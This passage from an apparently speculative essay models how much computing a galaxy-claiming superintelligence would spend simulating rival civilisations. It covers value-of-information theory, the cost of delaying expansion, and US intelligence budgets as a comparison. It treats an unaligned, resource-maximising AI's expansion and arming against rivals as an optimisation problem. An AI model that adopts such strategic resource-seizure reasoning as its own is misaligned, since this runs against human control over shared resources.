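The survey fits civilisations that the agent hasn't met and that don't know of it in particular. The agent wants to know how common different goals are among them, and one distant superintelligence can hardly change that. The survey also fits partners beyond the horizon, if the agent only needs to know the general distribution of their values. Miller and Turchin's scheme is such a survey, so their claim that the scheme would use many simulations and leave most resources for paperclips is consistent with the toy model.

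The contest applies to a neighbour that is trying to deceive or exploit the agent, such as a competing superintelligence on the same planet or a civilisation at a disputed border. The agent could spend a large share of its resources on modelling such a neighbour. An expanding agent might therefore run a relatively small survey for millions of years, then spend much more on a few neighbours once it meets them.

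Even against a neighbour, the contest model may overestimate the resources the agent would devote to modelling, because it assumes that enough modelling can always improve the agent's odds. A rival can sometimes prevent that by choosing at random, as in matching pennies. The model applies only if the rival makes exploitable mistakes or has secrets worth discovering.

### When a little information is worth nothing

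In the toy model, every improvement in the estimate changes the agent's defences a little. But many decisions are all-or-nothing, and a small amount of information may be useless for these. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under seemingly general conditions, the first tiny amount of information has no value. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains that if an agent has a limited number of acts worth considering and isn't on the borderline between two of them, evidence that hardly moves its beliefs won't change what it does.

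In the defence example, where the chance of a rival is 20 per cent, a detector that is right less than about 63 per cent of the time is worthless to the agent. Each percentage point of accuracy above that level adds 0.19 units of value, and a perfect detector is worth 7 units.

Suppose that accuracy starts at 50 per cent, the same as guessing, and that each extra percentage point takes the same amount of resources. At 0.13 units a point, a perfect detector takes 6.5 units and the agent should invest in it. At 0.15 units a point, a perfect detector takes 7.5 units, which is more than it is worth, and every less accurate detector also takes more than it is worth. A slight increase in the resources needed per point therefore cuts the agent's best spending from 6.5 units to zero.

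Free information never makes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser worse off, so if the first piece is worthless and later pieces are not, the returns must increase over some range. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* draws this conclusion from Radner and Stiglitz's result, but notes that they also gave examples where returns diminish from the start. According to *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, some ways of gathering information make the first piece worthless whatever the agent's preferences. Agents with very different final goals could then have the same reason to do either a lot of research on rivals or none.

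Whitmeyer shows that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. He measures it by how far the evidence is expected to move the agent's beliefs, and assumes that the agent picks the most useful kind of evidence for any given amount. Under these assumptions, even the first small amount has positive value, and further amounts never bring increasing returns. If the agent instead gets the least useful kind, the first small amount is worth nothing for almost any starting belief.

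The value of a search depends on the kind of evidence it produces. Suppose the agent has a telescope that can search 1 per cent of the sky perfectly, and the rival, if it exists, is equally likely to be anywhere in the sky. The agent has a 0.2 per cent chance of finding the rival, which would save 35 units, so the search is worth 0.07 units. A detector that covers the whole sky but is right only 51 per cent of the time is worth nothing. A superintelligence that designed its own research would prefer the telescope, but it might have no equally decisive way to learn what rivals want.

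Small agents are the most likely to spend nothing on modelling others. In a medical example in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, if fewer than 3,000 people have the disease, it's better to approve the treatment, which already looks promising, without running a trial. For larger populations, the best trial size grows roughly with the square root of the population. An agent that owned a thousand galaxies would be far above any such threshold, unless it thought the chance of meeting a rival was extremely small.

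Other agents can make the choice more extreme. Amir and Lazzati (2016) study games in which each player gains more from raising its own effort when the others raise theirs. If the quality of the players' information also improves at an increasing rate as they acquire more, each player will choose either the least or the most information available. An arms race meets the first condition, since each side has more reason to arm when the other does. It is unclear whether research on rivals also improves at an increasing rate, but it might if scattered clues about a rival made sense only once the agent had enough of them.

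### The price of waiting

Besides using computing power, the agent loses resources if it delays its expansion until the research is finished, because galaxies drift out of reach in the meantime. Toby Ord estimates this loss at one part in five billion of the reachable universe for each year of delay, which is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ per second. Running the 3 × 10²³ simulations in the starting case uses up the same share of the agent's resources as a delay of five billionths of a second.

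An agent that won't launch any probes until it finishes its survey should therefore run far fewer simulations. One planet-sized computer takes about a millionth of a second to run each simulation. In that time the agent loses as much as 6 × 10⁶¹ operations through delay, while the simulation itself uses 10³⁶. Using the larger figure as c in the toy model gives about 40 billion simulations, which take 11 hours. The loss from delay is then about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the agent's resources, trillions of times the share in the starting case but still very small. If rivals might claim galaxies first, and a year's delay lost the agent as much as a hundred-millionth of its resources, it should stop after about an hour and a half.

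The agent can avoid most of this loss by launching first and studying its rivals while the probes travel. A message sent a year after launch would take one year to catch probes moving at half the speed of light, and 99 years to catch probes moving at 99 per cent of it. Even then, the agent could get instructions to the probes on how to arm or what to offer a neighbour long before most meetings. It has a reason to finish research before launch only for choices it can't revise afterwards, such as how fast the probes set out.

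Once cosmic expansion has put every unclaimed galaxy out of reach, the agent no longer loses territory by waiting, so it can take as long as it likes over its research. But by then it will already have met nearly every neighbour it could ever meet, so it will have few encounters left to prepare for by surveying possible neighbours.

### Makers or mature rivals

A survey of civilisations shows where superintelligences come from, but the agent will have to deal with them long after they have outgrown their makers, so it may also want to model their mature behaviour. This could take far more computing power. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom says that simulating even one technologically mature civilisation might take a prohibitive amount of it. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, he says that simulators could end a run soon after the civilisation in it started to use too much computing power.

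The toy model extends to both kinds of research if mistakes about rivals' origins and mistakes about their mature behaviour add separately to the agent's loss. The best spending on each is then proportional to σ√c, with its own values of σ and c. If the two are equally uncertain but a model of mature behaviour takes a trillion times as much computing as a model of origins, the agent should run a millionth as many models of mature behaviour but spend a million times as much on them in total.

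How much the agent would spend depends on how detailed its models are. A rival that spreads 10⁸⁵ operations evenly over 10¹⁸ seconds performs 10⁶⁷ every second, so simulating all its activity for one year would take about 3 × 10⁷⁴ operations. With kσ² still at 0.01, the agent should run about 18,000 of these simulations, using a little over one two-millionth of its resources. Simulating the civilisations that build such rivals would take less than one part in 10¹⁹ of that amount. Simplified models would reduce the total, and the danger of running a hostile superintelligence might rule out the most detailed ones.

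A superintelligence could therefore spend heavily on studying rivals while having little interest in civilisations like ours. But it could also simulate a great many of these civilisations, because each simulation would take comparatively little computing.

### A human comparison

Governments already pay to find out what their rivals can do and intend to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* puts US intelligence spending for 2024 at $106.3 billion, with $76.5 billion for the National Intelligence Program and $29.8 billion for military intelligence. The government requested $115.5 billion for the two combined for 2026, and $81.9 billion for the national programme alone for 2027, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026).

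Congress capped regular defence spending for 2024 at about $886 billion. Intelligence spending was about 12 per cent of that, or about 0.4 per cent of the US economy. If a superintelligence put 15 per cent of its resources into defence and kept the same ratio of intelligence to defence spending, it would spend about 1.8 per cent of its resources on intelligence. That is far more than the optimal share in the survey model, but still far less than a quarter of its resources.

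The comparison is rough, partly because much of the intelligence money is inside the defence budget. The government also keeps nearly all the details of the national intelligence programme secret, so outsiders can't tell how much it spends on understanding rival states rather than on satellites, codebreaking or pursuing terrorists. And Congress may not have chosen the best amount.

The United States also knows that its rivals exist, can observe them directly and has to cope with their attempts to deceive it. Its spending is therefore a better guide to what a superintelligence might spend on modelling a known neighbour than on modelling civilisations it had never detected. The closest human equivalent to modelling undetected civilisations is the search for extraterrestrial signals, which has relied mostly on private money since Congress ended NASA's programme in 1993.
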